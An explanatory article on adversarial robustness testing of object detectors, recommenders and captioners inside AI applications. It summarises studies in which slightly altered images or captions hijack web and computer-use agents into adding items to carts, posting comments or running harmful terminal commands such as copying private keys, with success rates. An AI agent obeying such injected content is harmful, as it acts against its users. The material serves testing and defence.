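# Adversarial robustness testing of object detectors, recommenders and other non-LLM models inside AI applications

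## What these tests are and why a language-model test does not cover them

Adversarial robustness testing is the practice of attacking a trained model under agreed conditions to find out how it behaves when someone tries to make it fail. Ordinary tests measure how often a model errs on typical inputs, while adversarial tests look for the inputs that cause its worst errors, or for training data that would make it err later. The practice is much older than today's chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the earliest known attacks on a model's inputs to 1988 and the first known attack on training data to 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for computer worms.

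The NIST taxonomy separates predictive AI, which classifies, scores or ranks, from generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Most industrial applications still use predictive models, according to the taxonomy, but many newer products combine the two kinds. A mixed application combines a large language model (LLM), a conversational model trained on very large amounts of text, with other trained models, each of which is called a component. A component test examines one model's output, while an end-to-end test examines what the whole application finally does.

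### A shopping assistant as an example

Suppose a customer photographs a pair of running shoes in a friend's hallway and asks a shopping app where to buy something similar for under $100. An object detector finds and labels the shoes in the photo. A recommender then ranks the shop's running shoes for this customer. The language model receives the question, the label and the top of the ranking, and writes a reply with three suggestions.

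Outsiders can influence the data at every stage. The customer controls the photo, and anyone who made or placed an object in the scene controls part of it, such as a manufacturer who prints a pattern on a shoe. The recommender learns from clicks, orders and ratings, which anyone with an account can produce, and sellers write the titles and descriptions of the items it ranks. Those descriptions also go to the language model, so a seller could hide instructions in them. If the shop downloaded its detector from a public collection, whoever uploaded the file had access to it before the shop did.

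Real products have a similar structure. Amazon describes its Lens Live camera feature as a chain of models: a lightweight object detector on the customer's phone, a second model that matches the camera view against billions of products, and a language model that answers questions. The language model was part of Rufus, an assistant that Amazon renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) cites an Amazon executive as saying that more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025. The constructed assistant differs in having a recommender where Amazon describes a matching model.

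### What a detector and a recommender produce

A detector outputs a list of boxes. Each box has a position in the image, a class such as "running shoe", and a confidence score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of that class. A detector typically proposes several overlapping boxes for one object, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression sorts the boxes by confidence, keeps the highest-scoring one and discards those that overlap it (*From classical techniques to convolution-based models*, a 2024 review of detection algorithms). The application also sets a confidence threshold and ignores every box below it. In the shopping assistant, if all of a shoe's boxes score below the threshold, the rest of the chain receives no box for that shoe.

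To grade a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a drawn box of the same class closely enough. The usual yardstick is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Two ratios follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{all predicted boxes}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{all real objects}}$$

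Testers then go through the predictions from most to least confident, plotting precision against recall at each step. The average precision (AP) of a class is the area under that curve, and the mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP over all classes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) gives the two variants that researchers report most often: mAP@50, which requires an IoU of 0.5, and mAP@50:95, which averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

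Suppose the test photos contain four shoes and the detector returns five boxes. In order of confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. With the usual smoothing of the curve, AP is about 0.69. If an attacker hides the shoe that the detector had found most confidently, AP falls to about 0.42. The drop does not show which shoe disappeared or whether it was the attacker's target.

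A recommender starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell holds a click, an order or a rating, and most cells are empty. A common design assigns every user and every item a short list of numbers, and predicts a cell by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the products. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the filled cells, and the model uses them to score the empty ones. An item's numbers therefore depend on everyone who clicked it. A batch of new rows, such as those from fake accounts, can shift the item's rank for customers who have no connection with those accounts.

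The measure for such a shift is the hit rate at K (HR@K), the share of test users whose top K recommendations include the target item. If a certain shoe appears in the top ten for 12 of 1,000 test users before an attack and for 90 afterwards, HR@10 has risen from 1.2% to 9%. (In ordinary quality tests the target is an item that the user really chose, so a high value is good news there. In an attack test it is the item that the attacker is promoting.)

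### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker profile

Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives a wrong output, as the printed pattern on the shoe does. Poisoning means altering the training data, or the model itself, so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants, as the fake accounts do. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a poisoned detector might find the shoes in every test photo but miss them whenever a small yellow sticker is in view.

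Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They list three goals for attacks on predictive AI. An attack on availability makes the service useless or slow for everyone, an attack on integrity makes it produce the output the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its training data. Robustness tests cover availability and integrity but not privacy, because a privacy attack can succeed while every output stays correct.

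The attacker capabilities they list include control of the inputs at the time of use, some of the training data, the model's parameters, and the source code, as well as query access, which is the ability to send inputs and see the outputs. They also list a restriction that applies in some attacks, where the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels.

An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows its parameters, to black-box, where the attacker sees only its outputs. An attacker who cannot obtain the target model can often find or train a surrogate model for the same task, prepare the attack on the surrogate, and then use that attack on the target. This last step is called a transfer attack.

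An attacker profile puts these choices together: the assumed attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Budget is not a heading of its own in the NIST scheme, though it decides a great deal in practice. Three possible profiles for the shopping assistant look like this:

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of an imitation shoe | Photos of it return the class of a famous brand | A public detector as surrogate | A pattern printed on the shoe | One engineer, some weeks |
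| Seller on the platform | Own item enters customers' top ten | Outputs only | Clicks and orders from accounts the seller controls | The price of the accounts |
| Supplier of a ready-made detector | Photos with a certain sticker return no box | Complete | The model before delivery | A full training run |

No single test covers all three attacks. Testing for the imitator's attack requires searching over printable patterns, testing for the seller's requires retraining the recommender, and testing for the supplier's requires inspecting a model whose trigger nobody at the shop knows.

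### How a search for an evasive input works

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. A model with parameters $\theta$ receives an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and looks for a change $\delta$ to the input that makes the loss large:

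$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes that the test allows. It is very often defined by a perturbation limit, which means no pixel value may change by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. Without some limit the test would be pointless, since anyone can make a detector miss a shoe by painting the whole photo black. A pixel limit is only a rough substitute for requiring a feasible input, which is an altered input that the assumed attacker could produce and deliver in practice.

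The cheapest way to search is a single step. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ records, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign and moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who also explained why such tiny changes do so much harm. Consider a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, the step moves the total by $\varepsilon m n$. A photo of 640 by 640 pixels with three colours has about 1.2 million values. With weights of size 0.001 and a change of two brightness levels out of 255, far too little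 for a person to notice, the total moves by about 9.6. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel itself out and typically move the total by about 0.009, roughly a thousand times less. (The numbers are invented, and real networks are not linear, although Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are linear enough for the explanation to hold.)

Checking a detector on grainy or noisy photos does not count as an adversarial test. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits after a gradient-sign step. Networks trained with random noise did about as badly, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, while a network trained on gradient-sign examples misclassified 17.9%.

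One long step has a weakness, in that it relies on the slope at the starting point, and in a real network the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and measures the slope afresh each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the length of a step and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any value that has left the allowed range to the edge of that range. For example, if a pixel value starts at 0.50, with a limit of 0.03 and steps of 0.01, three steps upwards bring it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the slope changes sign after the second step, the value moves back down, which the single-step method could not have done. The attack raises the loss but is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the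 loss.

Mądry and colleagues had another reason to favour PGD. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find a much higher loss. They tested this on classifiers of small images, and they acknowledge that there may be isolated points with much higher loss that the restarts missed.

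Their results also show why a robustness figure should be reported with an attacker profile. Their hardened network for CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photos, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest white-box attack they tested and more than 64% under weaker black-box and transfer attacks.

Detectors are harder to attack than these classifiers. To hide a shoe, an attacker must defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes, because if only the highest-scoring box is removed, non-maximum suppression will keep the next one. An attack on a physical object must also work at different distances, at different angles and in different light, so attackers search for one using the average loss over many simulated views. Some attackers accept a visible change and compute an adversarial patch, a localised pattern that misleads the model without altering the rest of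 the image.

### The case for separate tests

Testing these components differs from testing the language model in how the attack arrives, how often the model under test changes, what a failure looks like, and which search and measurement methods apply.

Hostile prompts arrive as text, either through the chat box or inside a document or product description that the application passes to the model (indirect prompt injection). Attacks on the detector arrive as pixels, and attacks on the recommender arrive as clicks and item data. *AI security testing*, a guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, a community of software-security specialists, has separate threat lists for the two kinds of AI. For predictive AI, which includes recommendation systems, it lists evasion, model theft and poisoning. For generative AI, it lists prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive data and unsafe handling of output. When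 an application looks up documents before it answers, the guide treats the lookup as a second input channel that most prompt-based test suites do not exercise, and advises testers to examine it separately from the chat. The same reasoning applies to a camera or a click log, though the guide does not discuss the shopping assistant's exact arrangement.

The components also change at different rates. A shop that retrains its recommender every night on the previous day's clicks has a slightly different model each morning, and part of the training data comes from strangers. A test result from March may not describe the model in June. Vassilev and colleagues report the same weakness in detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators often retrain these on data from the running plant because the normal readings drift, and an attacker can use the retraining to make the detector treat corrupted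 readings as normal. Attackers can poison language models too, and the NIST taxonomy has entries for that, but recommenders change faster and routinely take in strangers' behaviour.

Routine monitoring can catch poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy, but poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases barely changes the accuracy figures. NIST describes this targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. For example, a recommender poisoned to rank one shoe higher can pass every quality check the shop runs.

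When a prompt attack succeeds, there is usually some text to examine, such as an instruction in the input, or a password or an insult in the output. A text filter has nothing to match when evasion succeeds against the detector or poisoning succeeds against the recommender. In the first case, the detector's output is missing a box, and the language model replies that it could not find a product in the photo, which is correct given what it received. In the second, the reply lists three real shoes at real prices but in the wrong order.

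The tests also differ in how they search for attacks and what they measure. Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can follow a gradient in small steps, but text and clicks are discrete, and altered text also has to keep its meaning. A tester of language models typically collects known attack prompts, varies them and pairs each with a check on the output, such as a search for digits after a request for somebody's phone number. A tester of detectors runs PGD and reports AP, while a tester of recommenders adds rows to the interaction table, retrains the model and reports HR@K. All of these tests share one measure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. ASR means little unless the tester also states whether that goal was a wrong output from the component or a wrong result from the whole application.

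Testing the detector directly is also faster. Vassilev and colleagues at NIST estimate that black-box attacks on image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per image. If every query has to go through the complete shopping assistant and a reply takes five seconds, 1,000 queries take 83 minutes, and attacking 500 photos one after another would take about 29 days. The detector alone answers much faster, and its confidence scores show whether a change to the image is bringing the attack closer to success, which the assistant's written reply does not. If the detector runs on customers' phones, as Amazon's does, a determined attacker might also extract its parameters and use its full gradients. Developers often compress models for phones by storing their numbers at lower precision. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can make the models less robust, so testers need to attack the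 version that ships.

### The case against, and what would settle it

A sceptic would argue that the money should go to end-to-end tests, because the customer never sees a box or a ranking score. If the detector misses the shoe and the assistant asks for another photo, the attack has delayed the customer by ten seconds. If the detector labels a running shoe as a handbag but the customer has asked about shoes, the language model may correct the error before it reaches the reply. A component test counts both as failures, and a white-box component test also counts failures that no real attacker could cause.

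*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) supports this view. It argues that weaknesses emerge from the whole stack of data, tools, users and software around a model, and that existing defences "rarely compose", meaning that combining protections that work individually rarely protects the whole application. If that is right, passing a set of component tests proves little about the product. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing both the whole application and its components. It advises testers to send attack prompts through the application's own interface, so that the test includes the production filters, and to test retrieval and the checks on tool use independently of the language model.

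The other objection is that some components are disappearing. A multimodal model, which takes images and text together, can answer directly from the hallway photo, so an application built on one has no separate detector and no boxes to compute AP from. It is hard to establish how quickly such models are replacing detectors in real products, and a company that needs real-time results on a phone has a reason to keep a small detector. The recommender is also harder to replace, because its value comes from the behaviour of millions of other customers, which a photo or prompt does not contain.

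Where the replacement does happen, attackers can still alter the pixels. Vassilev and colleagues report that combining modalities does not seem to make a model more robust if it is trained only on clean data. An attack on the image alone can mislead a multimodal model, and researchers have also built attacks on several modalities at once. The objection therefore holds for one measurement, the detector's AP, but somebody still has to search the pixels, because a set of hostile prompts would miss an altered photo in either design.

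Paired tests could settle the sceptic's remaining claim, that most component failures never reach the customer. Testers would run the same attacks, with the same attacker profile, against the component and the complete application, and record both results for every attempt. Suppose 80% of attacks hide the shoe from the detector, but only one in twenty of those leads to a harmful reply. The end-to-end attack success rate is then 4%, and the component figure alone would have greatly overstated the risk. The attacks would have to be adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defences they must defeat, including the language model's tendency to cross-check. Published defences have often withstood existing attacks and then failed against new ones designed for them, and cross-checking that happens to block attacks deserves no more trust than a defence built for that purpose.

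Paired tests would also have to check whether an end-to-end search with a realistic budget finds every harmful failure that a component search finds. If it does, the component search is redundant, but if it misses some that work on the live application, separate component tests are worth running. If the whole application fails even though every component passed its own test, that would be evidence against relying on component tests alone. For the multimodal question, testers would compare two versions of the same product, one with a detector and one without, using the same photos, perturbation limit and attacker's goal. For the recommender, they would repeat the same end-to-end test after each retraining to see how long a result stays true.

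## A web agent misled through its image captioner

A web agent is a program in which a language model operates a browser for a user, reading each page and choosing the next click or keystroke. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) at Carnegie Mellon University used the same altered images to attack a component of a web agent and the complete application. They changed a single photo on a page too slightly for a person to notice. In one configuration, the change gave the attacker control of the component's output in 92% of cases and of the agent's behaviour in 31%.

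### The attacker and the tasks

The tests took place in VisualWebArena, a research environment with three working websites: a classified-ads site, a forum modelled on Reddit and a shop. Wu and colleagues wrote 200 adversarial tasks for it. The attacker in these tasks is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who wants to influence somebody else's agent. This attacker cannot touch the user's request, the agent's instructions, other people's listings or the design of the site. They can change one image in their own listing, by at most 16/256 per pixel value, which leaves about 95% of the pixels on the screen as they were. (In a text version of the attack they can add a piece of writing to the listing, which is ordinary prompt injection.)

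The attacker has two kinds of goal. In "illusioning", the agent treats an item as something it is not, such as a different colour or the cheapest on the page. In "goal misdirection", the agent does something the user did not ask for, such as putting the attacker's item in the cart or adding a comment.

To build a task, Wu and colleagues took an ordinary VisualWebArena task that the best available agent could complete and picked an image the agent had come across while doing it. They then chose an adversarial goal from a set of templates and wrote a script to check whether the agent had reached it. Each run starts on the page with the altered image, so the agent is certain to see it. This is a sensible way to test the agent, but the success rates apply only to sessions in which the agent opens that page. If real agents opened the attacker's page in one session out of ten, a rate of 31% would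 fall to about 3% of all sessions.

### The captioner and two ways to alter an image

Some of the agents have a captioner, a model that writes a short description of each image on the page. The agent puts these captions into the language model's prompt along with the user's request and a screenshot. Wu and colleagues attacked a captioner called LLaVA. *Chain of Attack* (2025), a study of attacks on models of this type, describes LLaVA as a vision encoder connected through a projection layer to a language model called Vicuna. The captioner therefore contains a language model, unlike the detector and the recommender in the shopping assistant. But it sits between the pixels and the model that makes the decisions, as the detector does, and an attacker searches for a harmful input to either one in a similar way.

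The model that makes the decisions is called the policy model. Wu and colleagues used commercial models for this, including GPT-4V and GPT-4o, whose parameters the attacker does not know. LLaVA's parameters are public, and agents often run such preprocessing models on the user's own machine. The attacker can therefore choose a text $z$ and search for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that makes the captioner likely to write it:

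$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/256} \log p(z \mid x+\delta)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the captioner assigns to the text, and the condition under "max" keeps every pixel value within the limit. A gradient search such as projected gradient descent can solve this problem. The resulting captions need not resemble ordinary captions. One described a jet ski in a driveway and added that it was "actually the cheapest item on the page". Others were paragraphs of instructions that opened with a phrase such as "THIS IS VERY, VERY IMPORTANT!!!!!"

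When the agent has no captioner with known parameters, an attacker can instead use CLIP, a family of public models that convert images and texts into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting description are close together. The attacker alters the photo until CLIP places it near a false description ("a white cellphone") and far from the true one ("a black cellphone"), then shows it to the commercial model. This is a transfer attack, with CLIP as the surrogate, and it can only change what an image appears to show. Wu and colleagues prepared each image on four CLIP models at once. When the false description concerned something visible, such as a colour, GPT-4V wrote an equivalent caption for 71% of the altered images. With a single CLIP model, the share was 9% to 31%.

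### Agent graphs and edge weights

Wu and colleagues draw the agent as a graph to follow an attack through it. One node stands for the web page, one for the end of the task, and the rest for components such as the captioner and the policy model. An arrow, or edge, from one node to another means that the second takes the first one's output as input.

Suppose an edge carries an output $c$, for instance a particular caption. The adversarial influence of $c$, written $\text{AdvIn}(c)$, is the highest attack success rate that any later components could produce from it, provided that the attacker does not interfere with those later components. For a caption it is 1 if a policy model that followed the caption perfectly would reach the attacker's goal, and otherwise 0. The weight of an edge $e$ is the average influence of the outputs that pass along it:

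$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\left[\text{AdvIn}(c)\right]$$

In the paper's example, 80% of the captions direct the policy model towards an adversarial goal, so the edge from captioner to policy model has a weight of 0.8. The policy model follows such captions half of the time, so only 40% of its actions can lead to the attacker's goal, and the edge leaving it has a weight of 0.4. Wu and colleagues would call the policy model "robustifying" because it halves the attack's strength.

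The weight of 0.8 is an upper bound because it measures the damage the captions would do if the policy model always followed them. It does not depend on the agent's actual policy model, so a tester can measure it once and keep the figure when the developer replaces the language model. In the shopping assistant, the corresponding weight for the detector would be the share of altered photos that would produce the reply the attacker wants if the language model accepted the detector's output.

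The bound fails if the attacker can also reach a later component. Adding a component that reads the web page directly creates an edge of weight 1 from the page to that component, where the attack can regain strength. Some edges are unused in some runs, which limits their weight. If a checker accepts 40% of first attempts and the agent makes a second attempt only after a rejection, the edge into the second attempt can have a weight of at most 0.6.

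### From the caption to the agent's action

The 92% and the 31% come from the same configuration, in which GPT-4o was the policy model and the attacker knew the parameters of the LLaVA captioner. On the graph, they are the edge weights of 0.92 at the captions and 0.31 at the actions. GPT-4o thus carried out the attacker's goal in about a third of the cases where the caption pointed to it. The highest attack success rate in the study was 67%, for GPT-4V with the same kind of captioner. If its captions were corrupted just as often, GPT-4V followed nearly three quarters of the corrupted ones.

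| Agent | Attack on the image | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with LLaVA captions | White-box, on the captioner | 67% |
| GPT-4o with LLaVA captions | White-box, on the captioner | 31% |
| Policy model writes its own captions | Transfer from CLIP | 19% |
| No captions | Transfer from CLIP | 10% |

In an experiment reported in an earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the altered images by themselves and asked for captions. It described them accurately 95% of the time and never produced the attacker's text. But when the same image appeared in its screenshot with a false caption beside it, GPT-4V acted on the caption. The altered pixels had little effect on GPT-4V's own vision, and the damage came from the captioner's false text.

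In that version, success rates also differed between the two kinds of goal. Against GPT-4V with captions, 75% of illusioning attacks and 57% of misdirection attacks succeeded. For GPT-4o, the figures were 48% and 11%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the 11% figure could come from OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to prioritise instructions by their source. This would help the model ignore a command in a caption, but a caption that gives a false colour or price contains no command.

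An object detector writes no free text, so an attacker cannot make it produce "add this to the cart", and the misdirection figures don't apply to it. An attacker can still make it return a false class, which is a form of illusioning, and GPT-4o was much weaker against illusioning than against misdirection.

Removing the captioner would prevent attacks through it, but the effect on normal performance depended heavily on the language model. Without an attack, GPT-4V completed 82% of the selected tasks with captions and 60% without them. GPT-4o completed 74% and 73%, so the captioner added considerable risk for the newer model with almost no benefit. Wu and colleagues also tried having the policy model write the captions itself. Attacks prepared for LLaVA then succeeded in only 5% or 6% of illusioning tasks. However, this method needs many extra calls to a paid model, since 70% of the web pages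 had more than ten images.

Self-captioning also made the CLIP attack more effective, as the 19% and 10% in the table indicate. A policy model receives an image alone when captioning it, whereas in a screenshot the image appears small and surrounded by text. In a simulation with synthetic pages, the CLIP attack succeeded 55% of the time when the image was large and had no text beside it, and 13% when the image was small and text described the original item.

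### Adding an evaluator

Developers often add a component that checks the agent's work. In a reflexion agent, for example, an evaluator reads the record of an attempt and decides whether the agent has met the user's goal. If it rejects the attempt, it writes a comment on what went wrong, and the policy model tries again with that comment in its prompt.

Adding an evaluator reduced the attack's success rate from 31% to 25% when the attacker did not target the evaluator. When the attacker targeted both the evaluator and the policy model, the attack succeeded in 36% of cases, compared with 31% for the agent without an evaluator. Attacks on only the evaluator succeeded in 8% of cases. The policy model received clean input in those cases, so the evaluator must have rejected a good attempt and steered the next one towards the attacker's goal.

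Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in an agent that searches through several possible actions and scores them with a value function. Attacking the value function raised the attack success rate by a relative 20%. Both components improve performance on ordinary tasks, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have good reason to add them.

These results bear on whether developers can rely on a language model to cross-check what other components give it. The evaluator provided such a check, but its benefit of six percentage points disappeared once the attacker targeted it too. Wu and colleagues also tried simpler defences, such as instructing the model to rely on the image whenever it disagreed with its text description, but the gains were limited.

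### Component figures and end-to-end figures

Testing the captioner reveals the weakness in these agents, at a rate of 92%. Hostile prompts would have missed it, and so would a test of GPT-4V's own image recognition, because GPT-4V described the altered photos correctly. This is good evidence for testing a preprocessing model separately, at least where an attacker can obtain its parameters.

The captioner figure is weaker evidence about how much harm to expect. It is about three times the end-to-end rate for GPT-4o and less than 1.5 times the rate for GPT-4V, and nobody could have predicted either ratio from the captioner alone. A developer who switched from GPT-4V to GPT-4o would have halved the end-to-end rate without fixing the captioner. The rate could also rise if a later language model followed captions more faithfully.

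Several limits affect how widely the study's figures apply. The newest language model it tested is the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, and developers have since replaced every policy model it used. The attacker knew the captioner's parameters, so the 92% figure does not apply to a captioner that a company keeps on its own servers. Wu and colleagues describe their attacks as adapted versions of existing ones, so the results are a lower bound on the risk.

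### The same attack on other agents

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, repeated the attack with a stricter test, counting a run as a success only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item. On VisualWebArena, with the open model CogVLM and captions from the captioner BLIP-2, the attack succeeded in 8.9% of cases when the agent also received a text outline of the page, and in 9.3% when it received a screenshot with numbered marks. On two agents without a captioner, SeeAct and WebVoyager, they aimed the attack at the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, and the success rates were 14.5% and 15.6%.

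These figures show how much the result depends on what the tester counts as success. They are not a fair measure of progress since 2024, because the models are open and mostly old, and the captioner, tasks and definition of success all differ from those of the original study.

Han and colleagues then designed an attack for the whole sequence from page to click, and it succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average. Agents of this kind number the elements on a page and answer with something like "click 21", but an element's number changes whenever the page loads in a different order. The attack therefore rearranges the page many times during the search for a perturbation and each time targets the current number of the attacker's item, rather than a fixed text as older attacks did. It also targets only the words of the model's answer that reach the browser, which shortened the target text by 87.4%.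 The perturbation limit was 16/255, almost the same as in the earlier study.

The 91.9% success rate is a worst case, because the attacker had full access to the agent's code and the language model, and the rate was measured on page layouts that the search had already used. Still, a low end-to-end success rate is reassuring only if the attack was designed for the whole agent. Someone who tested these agents only with the older attack would have reported success rates of 9% to 16% and might have concluded that the agents were fairly safe.

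### Measuring each stage

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures three stages of an attack separately, which shows where the attack stops, as a single success rate does not. It tests computer-use agents, which operate a whole desktop and not just a browser. The attacker places an image patch on a web page to make the agent open a terminal and enter a harmful command, such as one that copies a private key or stops a service. The attack passes the first stage if the language model's output contains the target text, the second if the agent's software recognises that output as the intended action, and the third if the command has a real effect, such as the copied file being present on the machine.

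Liu and colleagues tested every combination of 15 harmful goals, two web pages, four harmless user tasks and five models, for a total of 600 cases. The attack produced the target text in 84.5% of cases, a recognised action in 47.0% and a real effect in 20.3%.

| Model | Target text | Recognised action | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
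| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

UI-TARS would rank as the most vulnerable model by the first measure and the safest by the last, where it scored zero. That zero had little to do with any defence, since Liu and colleagues report that the model clicked in the wrong places and repeated actions. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting. When an attack fails because the agent operates the page poorly, the protection may disappear with the next upgrade, and a tester can only notice this by recording the stages.

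Part of the loss between the first two stages arises outside the agent's software. Liu and colleagues describe the target-text measure as offline, while the later stages use a live web page, where rendering and cropping alter the patch slightly. In a control experiment, the patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at the spot it was made for, and in none of 96 trials at eight nearby spots.

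*AgentHijack* attacks the vision-language models that read the screenshot and choose the action, and each patch was made for the model it was tested on, so it offers no evidence about captioners or detectors. Its staged measures would suit those components well, with the component's output added as a first stage. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also measures stages separately, because existing studies define a successful attack in different ways. Current defences for web agents remained vulnerable to its adaptive attacks.

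### Object detectors that read the screen

Some agents use an object detector where Wu and colleagues' agent used a captioner. The detector is part of a screen parser, which finds the buttons, icons and text on a screenshot, draws a numbered box around each and passes a list of them to the language model. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that used one of two such parsers. One was OmniParser, and the other combined a general-purpose detector, GroundingDINO, with software that reads text.

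Their target was again the vision-language model behind the parser. They hid a harmful command in a desktop background or a social media image and required the parser's output to stay the same, because a changed set of boxes could have spoiled the attack. Their procedure included a step for undoing changes that created a new box inside the patch, but they never needed it. When they replaced OmniParser with the other parser without adjusting the images, the success rate without random sampling fell from 100% to between 40% and 62% in three of four settings, and to 98% in the fourth.

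This shows that small changes aimed at something else do not alter a screen parser's boxes. It does not cover changes aimed at the parser itself, and published attacks of that kind on an agent are hard to find. Such attacks could do more harm than a false caption. GPT-4o could compare a caption with the screenshot, and it disregarded about two thirds of the corrupted ones. If the parser misses a button, the button has no number, and an agent that can act only on numbered elements cannot press it, even if the language model recognizes it in the screenshot.

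## The OWASP procedure for scoping an evasion test

Before attacking a screen parser or the shopping assistant's detector, a tester has to decide which attacks to include. A shoe manufacturer can't use a pattern that works only if someone edits the image file, and an attacker with three weeks can't use a search that takes a year. OWASP AI Exchange's procedure for making these decisions, "Testing against Evasion", describes the test as a search for feasible inputs that cause wrong outputs with unacceptable consequences.

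The test checks three things:

- whether some inputs make the model give a wrong output;
- whether the application can slow down or stop someone who is searching for such inputs, for instance by limiting requests;
- whether an attacker could make a surrogate model and prepare the attack on that.

The procedure then has four steps: set feasibility criteria, search, check feasibility separately where it is uncertain, and conclude. None of them covers how to test whether the application can stop a search. A tester could do this by running the search from an ordinary customer account and noting whether and when the application blocks it.

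### Which inputs count as feasible

One group of criteria concerns anything that inspects inputs besides the model, such as an anomaly detector or a human reviewer. An attacker has to keep the change small enough to get past these checks, and the tester expresses that as a perturbation limit. OWASP AI Exchange lists several ways to define one, including three standard measures of a change $\delta$:

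$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of changed values} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The choice of measure matters because limiting each one permits different attacks. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes 1,000 of them by 0.1, which makes a faint spot of about 18 by 18 pixels. The three measures are 1,000, about 3.2 and 0.1. If the attacker instead spreads a change with the same $\|\delta\|_2$ evenly over all 1.2 million values of a 640 by 640 photo, each value moves by less than 0.003, which is under one brightness level out of 255. Both changes meet the same limit on $\|\delta\|_2$, although a person might notice the spot and could not notice the other change.

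The procedure also allows measures of how similar two images look, and rules for particular kinds of data, such as a decibel limit for sound.

The other criteria concern whether an attacker could produce the input at all, given how the application collects its data. Lighting, noise, interference and timing all affect this. For example, an attacker has little chance of making small, precise changes to an image that comes straight from a low-resolution camera.

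In a talk, Hammel demonstrated the problem using an altered picture of a 50 km/h speed-limit sign. The model classified the altered file as a stop sign with 97.6% confidence, but when given a smartphone photo of the same picture, it recognised the speed limit with 99.9% confidence. The perturbation also failed when he applied it to a picture of the sign in a different pose. He concluded that this kind of attack needs a "bit-perfect" input, and that larger stickers are more robust to noise.

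Apps often compress photos before uploading them, which can also destroy a small perturbation. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) judges black-box attacks by whether the change survives compression, evades automatic detection and escapes human inspection. It reports that existing methods tend to favour one of these properties at the expense of the others. A tester who checks only whether people notice the change may therefore accept an attack that compression would destroy.

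### The order of the searches

The procedure describes four kinds of search and when a tester may leave each one out. In it, "perfect-knowledge" means white-box and "zero-knowledge" means black-box.

| Search | What the tester works with | When the tester may skip it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target model's parameters | The attacker could not obtain the parameters |
| Black-box | The target model's outputs | An earlier search has already failed the model |
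| Transfer | A surrogate model | Nobody could find or make a surrogate, or an earlier search has already failed the model |
| Heuristic | Knowledge of the subject | No promising change suggests itself, or an earlier search has already failed the model |

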